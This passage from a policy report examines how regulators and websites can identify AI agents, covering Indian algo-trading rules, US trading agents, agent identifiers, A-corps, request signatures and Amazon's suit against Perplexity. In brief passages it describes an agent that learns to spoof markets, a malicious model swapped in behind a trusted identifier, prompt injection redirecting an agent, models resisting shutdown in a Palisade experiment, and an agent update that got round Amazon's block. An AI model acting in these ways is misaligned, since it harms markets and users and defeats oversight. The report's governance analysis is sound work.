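India has gone furthest towards identifying individual trading programs. Its market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), set out the framework in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025). It covers ordinary investors who trade through an API, which connects their software directly to a broker's. The rules were due to start in August 2025, but most brokers needed more time. SEBI let brokers that were ready start that October and required all brokers to comply from 1 April 2026 (SEBI, 2025). Brokers that missed the interim deadlines could not take on new retail customers for this kind of trading from 5 January 2026.

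A company that sells trading algorithms must join an exchange's approved list, and the broker must also vet the company. The broker then needs the exchange's permission for each algorithm and for any change to it. The exchange issues an identifier that goes on every order from the algorithm, and it can use a kill switch to stop orders with that identifier. This lets the exchange shut down a faulty algorithm without cutting off the broker or the broker's other customers.

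SEBI makes the broker the "principal" and the algorithm company its "agent", in the ordinary legal sense of both terms. The investor still owns the money and takes the profit or loss, but the broker answers for the algorithm company and is solely responsible for handling investors' complaints. An investor who has lost money can therefore complain to the broker without first working out which company's software failed.

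Investors who write their own programs face lighter rules. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* of India's National Stock Exchange, an investor whose program sends more than 10 orders per second must register it through the broker and may share it only with close family. Below that rate, the orders carry a standard tag that marks them as automated but doesn't identify the program. In either case, the investor must connect from a fixed (static) IP address that the broker has approved. Customers who buy an algorithm don't need their own static address, because the algorithm must run on the broker's servers.

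The threshold measures speed, which is a poor guide to how independently a program acts. An AI agent that reads the news once each morning and puts its owner's savings into one share would place far fewer than 10 orders per second, and would probably need no registration if the owner had built it. The fixed address requirement could be more of an obstacle, since an agent running on an AI company's servers would normally connect from that company's addresses. Its owner might have to relay the orders through her own computer.

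SEBI also distinguishes algorithms by how much the user can see. A *white-box* algorithm has disclosed rules that someone else could reproduce, such as "sell half if the price falls 5%". The user of a *black-box* algorithm cannot see or reproduce its logic. Its seller must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on the algorithm, and register it again whenever its logic changes. A language-model agent would most likely count as a black box, since even its developer cannot fully state the rules it follows. Treating every model update as a change of logic might force a seller to register the same product many times a year, but exempting updates could soon leave the exchange's approval out of date.

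### Trading agents for ordinary customers

American brokers began opening accounts to language-model agents in 2026 without any comparable registration system. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the broker Public did so on 31 March, Robinhood on 27 May and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase on 11 June. Robinhood at first let technically minded customers connect outside agents. At the end of September it began offering all of its roughly 29 million customers agents inside its app, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Roberts's *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026) reports that by then more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts and agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times a day per account, so the figure presumably includes requests for information as well as trades.

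The agent trades from a separate account, and the customer decides how much money to put in it. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that a connected agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's accounts but can place trades only in the agentic one. This is better than sharing a password because it turns part of the agent's scope into a technical limit. If the customer puts in $500, the agent cannot spend the $20,000 in her other account, though it can see that balance and pass the information to the company that runs the model. A customer who allows borrowing or options in the agentic account could lose more than she put in. Customers can also require the agent to ask before each trade, and Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes this setting as on by default.

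Wealth Professional's *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* adds that customers can disconnect an agent with one tap and that support staff can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did. But disconnecting an agent may not cancel the orders it has already placed. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, warned that switching it off would not cancel orders Robinhood had already received. A European firm's kill function must be able to cancel such orders if they have not yet traded.

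Under Robinhood's terms, the customer assumes all risk for the agent's orders, and Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party agents. Robinhood cannot as easily disclaim involvement with the newer agents, which it hosts and connects to its own trading tools, even though other companies supply the models. Roberts reports the company's view that hosting an agent is not giving financial advice, and that a customer who follows its suggestions is in much the same position as one who asked the internet or a friend. However, these agents can also place the customer's orders, which a friend usually does not do.

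These terms can settle whether Robinhood or its customer bears a loss, where a court would enforce them, but a contract with a customer cannot release a broker from its duties to its regulator. The law firm Debevoise's analysis *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) concludes that the existing US rules apply fully to agents. The broker that provides access to an exchange must apply the market access rule to an agent's orders, whatever the customer has agreed to. It is less clear whether the broker, or the company that built the model, also owes the customer the duties of an investment adviser.

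Seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the SEC that question and a dozen others in June 2026. Their letter, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), asked whether a customer's choice to use an outside agent reduces any of the broker's obligations, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had required funding limits, trade approvals or transaction logs, and whether it had studied the risk that agents trained on similar data would all buy or sell at once. A limit on each customer's account would not prevent that, since thousands of agents could each make a small, permitted trade in the same direction. The lawmakers requested answers by 31 July. No public reply could be found on 13 August, according to the blog elmerdata.ai.

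FINRA has so far offered advice about agents without writing new rules for them. Its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) warns that agents may exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where a person should approve an agent's actions and how to track and restrict the agent. For generative AI in general, it mentions logging prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used. In January 2026 Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post on FINRA's website, listed six kinds of agent that brokers were beginning to explore, including some that devise trading strategies and carry out the trades, and stressed that the post created no new requirements. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) says that the 2027 report covers agents again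 and that FINRA wants brokers to tighten their controls on AI. FINRA's advice is mostly about agents that brokers use in their own business, so it leaves open how closely a broker should supervise a customer's own agent.

### Spoofing and intent

A spoofer places large buy orders that he does not want filled, to make other traders think demand is rising. He then sells to them at a higher price and cancels the large orders. Honest traders also cancel orders constantly as prices move, so cancellation by itself proves little. The US law on futures trading therefore defines spoofing by the "intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

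With an ordinary program, prosecutors can look for that intent in the person who commissioned it. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, was the first person convicted under the provision. The programmer who wrote his software testified that Coscia had wanted it to act like a decoy, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Coscia* (2017). Writing a tool that someone else uses for spoofing is weaker evidence of intent than commissioning one, and prosecutors had less success against Jitesh Thakkar, a programmer whose company wrote software for another spoofer. In 2019 the judge acquitted him on one charge, the jury could not agree on the others, and the government dropped the case.

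Suppose a customer tells an agent to make as much money as it can from wheat futures, and the agent finds that placing and cancelling large orders is profitable. Neither the customer nor the developer asked for this spoofing, and perhaps neither knew about it. FINRA has warned of a related risk, that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to harm investors or markets. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, note that the CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for their algorithms' trades, but they think it is unclear how those precedents apply to a system that places and withdraws orders by its own logic. In a December 2024 advisory, CFTC staff reminded firms that existing law covers their use of AI, but did not address whose intent would count.

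The agreement for Robinhood's employee testers made each of them responsible for any spoofing by the agent "regardless of whether you intended it". That may decide who bears the cost, but a private contract cannot create the intent that a criminal offence requires. Another CFTC rule, against fraud and manipulation, also covers recklessness. It might apply to a customer who noticed the pattern in the agent's trading and let it continue, but it would be much less useful against one who never looked at the trades.

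The EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation largely by whether orders give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading signal, so a regulator can impose a fine without proving intent. This standard is easier to apply to an agent than a test of intent, but it is more likely to punish a trader whose cancelled orders misled others by accident. The regulation allows a defence for trades that had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice, but an agent's owner may struggle to show those reasons if nobody recorded them.

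American regulators can also act against the broker. FINRA already faults firms that fail to monitor customers' orders for signs of spoofing, and it only has to examine a firm's surveillance to do so. The same approach would work for an agent's orders if the broker could see enough of them. An agent that spread its orders across accounts at five brokers might look harmless to each one, and only someone who connected the accounts could notice the pattern.

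## What an agent's identity refers to

A regulator that wants to connect an agent's orders at five brokers, or a council that wants to know which software drew a bad plan, needs an identifier and must first decide what it refers to. This is easy for people, since each has one body, but an agent can be copied, stop for a month and resume, or switch to a different model between two messages.

Philosophers have their own version of this question, the *individuation problem* of which AI processes and outputs belong to the same mind. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain why it is difficult to identify the mind with either the model or the hardware. The same model can behave very differently from one conversation to the next. A provider may process successive messages of one conversation in New York, Texas and California, and one chip can serve several conversations at once.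 They defend the view that the individual is the model as it runs in a single conversation, though they also see promise in views based on the persona a model adopts. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers to count a conversation as one individual even when it passes from one model to another. If the software company switched models halfway through the bakery's application, Chalmers would count one agent, while Beckmann and Butlin's view would give two.

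A council can leave this question open, because it only wants to know which applications to recheck, which software to block and whom to write to. One identifier is unlikely to serve all three purposes. A familiar writing style doesn't help either. Loi argues in *This Is So Claude!* (2026) that someone who recognises a reply as typical of Claude has recognised a manner, which another model or a human parodist could reproduce.

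### Five places to attach an identifier

Suppose the bakery's agent applies for the pavement licence on Monday, the developer updates the underlying model on Wednesday, and the owner copies the agent, including its memory, on Friday to handle a second shop. An official then notices that the first plan lists 2 metres of remaining footway when there would be only 1.2. The council's options then depend on what it attached the identifier to.

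| Identifier attached to | After the model update | After the copying |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Changes | Both copies share it with every other agent built on that model |
| A running instance | Changes when a new run starts | Each copy has its own |
| The deployment (model, instructions, tools and memory) | Stays the same, unless the rules treat the update as a new agent | Both copies carry it |
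| The operator's account | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| The principal | Stays the same | Stays the same |

An identifier for the **model** could be a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files change. With it, the council could recheck every application prepared with the old model. But the council could not use the hash to suspend only the bakery's agent, and because most agent products rely on models from three companies, blocking one model might shut out a large share of applicants. The council would also need proof that the agent was running the model it named. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who registers a valid identifier, builds a good reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious model. The paper's remedy combines a fingerprint of the model, a record of the agent's usual behaviour, a cryptographic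 identifier and a link to a responsible human. The behaviour record might reveal a swap, but a legitimate update can also change behaviour, so the council would still have to find out which had happened.

A **running instance** is one run of the agent, such as Monday's session. An identifier for it would let the council ask the software company for that session's records, which might show whether the agent misread a measurement or followed instructions that someone had hidden in a web page. But the session is over, so suspending it would achieve nothing.

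Most people who say "my agent" probably mean the **deployment**. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, go further and treat the model as replaceable, along with the server. On their account, the lasting parts of an agent are its assigned identity, its memory, and its code and instructions. They moved a working agent to a new server and from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and it kept its memory and the record of its past tasks. They don't claim that it behaved the same way afterwards. With an identifier of this kind, the council could write to the agent on Thursday about Monday's plan and expect it to have the file, but could not assume that the result of a test it passed before Wednesday still applied.

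Copying is harder to deal with. From Friday, two agents carry the same identifier, and either could answer the council or withdraw the application. Zhao and Zhao's system allows only one copy to act with authority at a time, and cuts off the old copy before a new one starts. They acknowledge that this would not stop a malicious copy with its own working password, so somebody would have to cancel that password.

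If the software company had its own **operator's account** with the council, officials could limit how many applications it sent each day or block them all, but they could not tell the bakery's agent from those of the company's other customers. An identifier for the **principal**, here the bakery, stays the same after both the update and the copying, and it is the one the council needs to grant or revoke a licence. But it doesn't show whether the owner or her software filled in the form, or which of her two agents did.

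### Instance IDs and traceable identity

Much of the current discussion goes back to *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which developed some brief earlier suggestions into a full proposal. The proposal attaches an ID to an instance, which is defined by a user and a history of interaction and is roughly one chat session. The ID contains an identifier, with one part for the system and one for the instance, and a set of attributes. The attributes might include a description of the system, a list of past incidents and links to related instances.

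The proposal uses these links to handle copying. A session that someone saves and reopens keeps its ID. If a user splits a session into two branches, each branch gets a new ID with a link to the original. An agent assembled from several others gets a new ID with links to its parts. When the underlying model changes, the system part of the identifier also changes. In the bakery's case, an official who found the faulty plan could follow the links to the agent at the second shop and check its application too. This works only if the copying happens through the software company's own system. Chan and colleagues point out that a user can paste the contents of an old session into a new one, which leaves no link.

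One of the paper's examples is an agent that sets up several others, perhaps at different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records the ID of each agent that calls, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The paper concedes that IDs might only save time here, since the police could also trace internet addresses. A signed ID can also be wrong. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system description, so an ID that pointed to that description would have been genuine but out of date.

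Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents make payments or contact people. They suggested that services might slow down agents without IDs but should still let them in. Otherwise, people who run their own agents could be locked out until someone offered them an easy way to get an ID.

By 2026 the idea had wider support. The second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), an AI safety report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, each agent should have a unique identifier that others can verify, and non-transferable credentials with a stated scope and an expiry date. This should let others check what they are dealing with, trace actions afterwards, and step in when an agent malfunctions.

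The principle is more specific than the 2024 proposal about who should do the work. The model's developer should announce material changes, such as further training, and whoever deploys the agent should then have its credentials confirmed again. A council that relied on such credentials would at least have known about Wednesday's update. However, Bengio and colleagues don't say how large a change must be to count as material, and developers who update their models often would have good reason to count only large changes. They also note that some agents exist only for one short task, which makes lasting credentials impractical. China is drafting national standards with separate identifiers for an agent's software package and for each instance, which would let an official look up both the product and the particular run.

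Governments have the same problem with their own AI agents. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said the government still had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) compares what is needed to a digital birth certificate. The comparison works less well when an agent is copied, because the copy would include the original's certificate.

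### A company run by AIs

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity. *Thin* identity connects an AI's actions to a responsible human. *Thick* identity separates AIs from one another as agents with stable goals of their own, so that the law can penalise the right one.

They explain the second idea with imaginary twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. But if the twins only want one of them to succeed and don't mind which, Anna will happily confess to protect Betty, and the law has to treat the two as one. A hundred copies of an AI might likewise share a goal, or each might want to be the one that achieves it.

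It is hard to tell from outside what an agent's identity refers to. Agents split into swarms, work with models from other companies, have their parts replaced one by one and vanish when a task ends. Nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings, and its behaviour can mislead. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted being shut down did so more often when told that no other copy existed. They take this as a sign that some models care about their copies as they do about themselves, though the warning may just have made the shutdown sound more final.

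Arbel and colleagues' solution is the *A-corp*, short for algorithmic corporation, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. An AI manager would hold the A-corp's private key, a secret code for making digital signatures, and could issue tokens that give other AIs limited permissions. A token might allow purchases of up to $100, or only let its holder view settings. A registry would record the A-corp's owners and the matching public keys, which anyone could use to check a signature. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require agents to register before taking significant actions in public.

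If the bakery had an A-corp, its agent would sign the application with a token that authorises one pavement licence and a £500 fee. The council could check the signature and the limits within a second. The A-corp would still be the applicant, so neither the model update nor the copying would matter.

A valid signature shows that someone with the A-corp's key or token authorised the application, but not which AI prepared it. One agent may draw the plan and another sign it, or two copies may use the same token. Arbel and colleagues accept this, and count it as an advantage that a bank need not care whether two instances are "the same" agent. That seems right for a bank deciding whether to make a payment, but a council trying to work out whether the old model or the new one misreads measurements would also need version records.

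Arbel and colleagues' account of thick identity relies on a prediction about how AIs would behave. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, so the AI manager of an A-corp would share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money and disappear. Each surviving A-corp would act like a single agent, and the threat of losing assets would deter it from causing harm.

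No A-corp exists yet, so this is untested. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, but a model that reacts to stated payoffs might still be careless with a company's money over several years. Human ownership of the money also weakens the incentive. Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner whose aims differ from the AI's might withdraw everything and close the A-corp, though they think some owners would let a successful AI spend part of the money on its own goals. If an agent only wants what its owner asked for, fining its A-corp would be much like fining the owner, which the law can already do.

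### Shared keys and empty companies

Suppose the bakery's AI manager carelessly gives its master key to the drawing agent, which uses it to apply for tables outside a dozen other shops. Arbel and colleagues would treat these applications as the A-corp's own, and the A-corp could not argue that an AI had exceeded its authority. This lets the council rely on any valid signature and gives the A-corp a strong reason to issue narrow tokens. But the rule as they state it has no exception for a thief who copies the key. The bakery could revoke the key once it noticed the theft, but it would still be responsible for everything the thief had signed.

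Keys are also a poor way to count participants. Ten businesses that shared one key would look like a single applicant, and a rival café with forty A-corps could send forty objections to the bakery's tables. The registry would show that all forty had the same owner, but Arbel and colleagues suggest that the other party to a transaction need not normally see who the owner is, so the council might not find out. They expect registration fees and the cost of funding each A-corp to discourage people from creating too many, but whether this works depends on how high a legislature sets those amounts.

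An A-corp may also have few or no assets. If it holds £500 and a pedestrian who trips over a badly placed chair has a claim for £20,000, the pedestrian may recover only £500. Arbel and colleagues would limit the owners' liability to what they put in, as with an ordinary company. They point out that courts can make owners pay when a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud, and that owners remain liable for their own negligence. The pedestrian could still be worse off than today, because an owner who trades in her own name is personally liable for her business's debts, and an A-corp might shield her.

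Arbel and colleagues are willing to drop limited liability if it works badly. Compulsory insurance would be a more direct remedy. Bradford already asks for £10 million of cover, and if the policy extended to mistakes by software, the insurer would pay whichever AI had drawn the plan. (Whether an AI should be a legal person for purposes of liability is a larger question.)

### Identifying only the human

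The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, argues that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among humans when AI causes harm. On this view, the council only needs to know that the bakery applied. The bakery's identity doesn't change when a developer updates a model, and the owner has money and a reputation to lose. She can use any software she likes, including a free program on her laptop, without registering it, but she can't escape the rule on false statements by blaming an agent.

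Arbel and colleagues reply that if a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, a law that could punish only Walmart would miss the person best able to prevent the killings. Agents also make many decisions that their users can't foresee or check, so penalizing the user will often prevent nothing. But the employee, like a lawyer facing disbarment, has something of their own to lose, while penalties on an agent still fall on the people and companies behind it.

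A better reply is that identifying an agent helps trace and contain errors, whether or not software can be punished. Suppose 300 cafés send in plans with the same error. A council that records only the applicants would see 300 careless cafés, not the one drawing agent that produced every plan. It couldn't block that agent while letting the cafés apply by hand. Chan and colleagues compare their IDs to aircraft tail numbers, which link to each plane's maintenance and incident history. An airline may have to pay for a crash, but investigators still need to know which plane it was and who last repaired it.

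An institution can therefore choose a person-linked identifier, an agent-linked one or both. Estonia's planned code for agents is linked to a person, which suits services where the main concern is whose rights are at stake. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, favours a combination in which, according to Bengio and colleagues, an agent should prove on whose behalf it acts while remaining identifiable as an agent. For a pavement licence, the bakery's name and each agent's product and version would probably be enough. An exchange that may need to stop one faulty agent within seconds also has to identify the deployment.

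Agent-linked identifiers create a privacy risk. Chan and colleagues warn that services could use a long-lasting ID to follow an agent from site to site, as advertisers do with cookies, and learn a great deal about its owner. A new identifier for every session would make tracking harder, but it would also prevent a reliable agent from building a record and make a ban on a single agent pointless.

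## Proving which agent is acting, and agents that conceal themselves

An identifier is easy to copy. If the bakery's agent only typed its product name and version into the council's form, a rival café's software could type the same words. A password is better proof, but the owner has to reveal it to whoever uses it, and anyone who learns it can impersonate her. A digital signature lets an agent prove that it holds a secret without revealing it.

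### Keys, signatures and certificates

The software company that runs the bakery's agent generates a *key pair*, two large numbers that are mathematically linked. It keeps the *private key* secret and publishes the *public key*. To sign a message, the agent runs an algorithm that combines the message with the private key and produces a short string of data, the *signature*. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. The check succeeds only if exactly that message was signed with the matching private key, so changing "four tables" to "fourteen tables" makes it fail. This works only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

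A public key doesn't show who owns it, so an impostor can generate a key pair, claim that it belongs to the software company, and sign valid messages with it. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular company or website. The council trusts the certificate because it already has the public key of the *issuer*, the organisation that signed it. Browsers do the same for every secure website, using a built-in list of issuers.

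A certificate is only as reliable as the issuer's checks. For an ordinary website, the issuer usually checks only that the applicant controls the domain name, so a fraudster who registers a plausible name can get a genuine certificate within minutes.

### One signed request

Websites often identify automated visitors by the name a program gives itself, which anyone can copy, or by its internet address, which may have belonged to someone else last month if it comes from a rented data centre. Web Bot Auth, a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, would replace these identifiers with signatures. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how this would work. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. Their draft builds on HTTP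 Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing the requests that programs send to websites.

For the bakery's application, the process would go like this:

1. The software company generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a *key directory*, a small file at a standard location on its own website.
2. The agent prepares a request to the council's portal and lists the details it will sign. These are the portal's domain name, the address of the key directory, the times of signing and expiry, an identifier for the key, and a tag that marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature.
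3. The agent signs the list and adds three headers, which are lines that travel ahead of a request's contents. One gives the directory's address, one states what the signature covers and when it expires, and one holds the signature itself.
4. The portal reads the directory's address and, unless it already has the key, fetches the directory over a secure connection. The website's certificate shows that the directory came from that domain.
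5. The portal rebuilds the list from the request it received and checks the signature with the public key. If anyone has altered a listed detail, the check fails.

The council can now log the directory's address, limit how many requests it accepts from that source, or block it. The address stays the same when the company replaces its keys, so the portal will still recognise the company's agents. But the address identifies the company's service, not the bakery, so the council needs a separate grant of authority to know whom the agent acts for. Meunier and Major recommend separate keys and directories for any agents that a company wants others to tell apart.

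Sometimes the portal can't complete the check, perhaps because the company's website is down. Meunier and Major advise treating such a request as unverified, not invalid. Otherwise one company's outage would make all its customers' agents look like forgeries.

The standard is unfinished, but companies have begun to use it. According to a blogger's guide, *web-bot-auth*, the working group was due to submit its specifications by the end of April 2026. The IETF's document history for *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows the group approved its first version only on 1 September. The guide reports that OpenAI already signs requests from Operator, its browser agent, and that Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and the hosting company Vercel check such signatures.

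### Tokens that work for anyone

Many agents present a *token* instead of signing their requests. A token is a string of data that a service issues after a user logs in or grants access. A *bearer token* works for anyone who holds it. An API key, the code that many services give to programs, has the same weakness and often gives access to everything the service offers. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the agency's identity specialists, warns that agents carry these secrets across networks and tools, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

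A service can instead bind a token to a key pair. The post recommends a method called DPoP, in which the agent must present the token and also use its private key to sign a short statement about each request. A thief who finds the token in a log file can't use it without that key, but one who controls the agent's computer might steal the key too or get the agent to sign.

A signature that covers too little of a request can also become a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use. At minimum, Meunier and Major require a signature to cover the portal's domain name, but not the page address or the contents of the form. A dishonest company that relayed the bakery's traffic could therefore copy the signature onto a different application and send it to the same council. The signature would work until it expired, and they recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Agents can also sign the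 page address and a digest of the contents, but this is optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. A council that accepts applications should require both.

### Shared passwords and NIST's project

NIST wants to find out how far existing standards can solve these problems. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked for comments by 2 April on a project that would build and document working examples. They asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, how to issue, update and revoke its keys, and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action. They also asked how to keep logs that nobody could alter unnoticed.

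The candidate standards include OAuth, which lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password, and SPIFFE, which gives identities to running programs. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for Galluzzo's talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The talk, listed for 10 November, was to explain how they had shaped the project, which the entry still describes as planned.

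*Back to the Future* draws on those comments and argues mainly that agents are bringing back old security mistakes. The most basic is credential sharing. If the bakery owner gives an agent her password, she could later blame the software for something she did herself. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The same problem arises when someone runs an agent on her computer under her own user account, where it can usually open whatever she can.

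Companies can fix this for agents they run themselves. It is harder for a business that deals with the public, because it doesn't control its customers' agents and may not be able to tell an agent from a customer. The FIDO standards group is exploring ways to give agents their own login credentials, tied to a user's identity, but the work is at an early stage. The post concludes that for consumers the "secure path" must also be the "easy path". If declaring an agent to the council took a week of paperwork, the bakery owner would probably just log it in with her own password.

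Asking the user to approve each step doesn't fully solve the problem either. Attackers sometimes flood a person with login prompts until the person approves one to make them stop. An agent that asks for permission too often can likewise cause *consent fatigue*, training its user to click "allow" without reading. The record would then show that the user consented to a plan she never looked at. One possible remedy is to have her approve a list of actions before the agent begins. The post also describes a separate risk, in which an agent uses a request for more information to ask for a password and can then impersonate its user.

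### What a valid signature does not prove

According to Meunier and Major, a successful check shows that someone with a key from the directory signed the listed details. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again at another, and the draft includes nothing to prevent this. It is designed for honest operators who want services to recognise them.

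An honest operator's agent can also go wrong while its credentials remain valid. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, telling the agent to send its owner's insurance certificate somewhere else. An agent that reads the page may follow the instruction and sign the request, and the receiving service will find nothing wrong with the signature. Hiding commands in material an agent reads is called *prompt injection*. Even without an attacker, a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee how it will behave, as Otsuka and colleagues note.

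A service also cannot immediately tell a stolen key from a safe one, because the draft has no method of revocation. The software company can delete a stolen key from its directory, but services that have saved a copy of the directory will keep accepting the key until they refresh that copy. In the draft's example, services may keep their copy for a day, and a thief could submit many applications in that time.

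The signature algorithms may also need replacing. A powerful enough quantum computer could work out the private keys behind the signatures most websites use today. NIST has published post-quantum standards designed to withstand such a machine, but somebody might find a weakness in the newer algorithms too, so a council would be unwise to build its system around any one of them.

Meunier and Major's design makes replacement fairly easy for the operator, which can publish a new kind of key beside the old one. The council's software would also have to support the new kind, and the signatures would be bigger. An Ed25519 signature, a common type today, is 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum standards, needs 2,420, a noticeable increase if every request carries a signature. Old records are a harder problem, because anyone who learned how to derive private keys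 from an old type of public key could forge an application and date it 2026. A council that keeps signed applications as evidence would need independent proof of when it received them.

### Agents that look like their users

Signatures do little to expose an agent whose operator wants to hide it. Hardly any human visitors sign their requests, so a missing signature isn't evidence of software. Meunier and Major argue that a service can't tell from an unsigned request whether the sender is a person, a program or someone trying to avoid detection.

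The hardest case is an agent inside the user's own browser. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with a built-in assistant. According to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser carries out these instructions on the user's computer. The website therefore receives clicks from the user's usual internet address, in a session where the user has already logged in. The AI model that generated the clicks runs elsewhere and never contacts the website.

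A service can still look for unusual behaviour, such as a long form filled in within two seconds or a pointer that always lands on the exact centre of a button. But the developer can change these behaviours after learning which ones exposed the agent. Amazon put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet on 19 August 2025 and alleges that Perplexity got around it with an update within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

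Detection also produces mistakes. Suppose a council receives 1,000 applications, 50 of them from undeclared agents. A detector that catches 80% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people would stop 40 agents and 19 people, so about a third of the applicants it stopped would be human. Some of them might be disabled people whose assistive software operates the browser in unusual ways. A shop might accept that error rate, but a public office would at least need a quick way for people to get past the block. It could also limit what any account may do, whether a person or an agent is using it, or ask for proof that an applicant is human.

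### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

The first big court fight over undeclared agents is between Amazon and Perplexity. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer complained that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently" in Amazon's store (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a trial judge barred Perplexity from letting the assistant in its Comet browser use the store. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

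On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the decision the first federal appeals ruling on how this law applies to agents. The law punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, and the judges reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user is accessing Amazon's computers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the requests came from the user's browser and that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using agents.

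The decision is narrow. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the judges limited it to the facts before them and wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog that published McCarthy's article, thinks the opinion invites courts to look closely at how much a company does to operate an agent. An agent that ran entirely in its maker's data centre would probably be harder for the maker to defend than Comet was for Perplexity.

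Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If Amazon can prove that accusation, the facts the judges relied on may change.

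So far, the appeals court has decided only that Amazon is unlikely to win under the two computer-access laws. It has not decided whether an agent must identify itself, or whether a website's terms can require it to. If courts do enforce such terms, the user will be the one who has broken them. Similarly, a council that banned agents in its terms could penalise a bakery owner who used one, but would have no direct power over the company that supplied the software.

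On 20 September, Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's assistant Muse. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent had broken Amazon's terms. The block suggests that Amazon can detect at least some undeclared agents. Meta had already said that Muse keeps what users share in secure storage and can use a password without seeing it. That might stop the agent from leaking the password, but it doesn't show the website who used it.

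### Objections to compulsory identification

Several groups that defend civil liberties online took Perplexity's side in the appeal. The Knight First Amendment Institute supported the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), and the browser maker Mozilla joined the EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). Because the case was about computer-crime law, these groups could oppose Amazon's reading of that law and still favour voluntary identification. But there are good reasons to worry about requiring every agent to identify itself.

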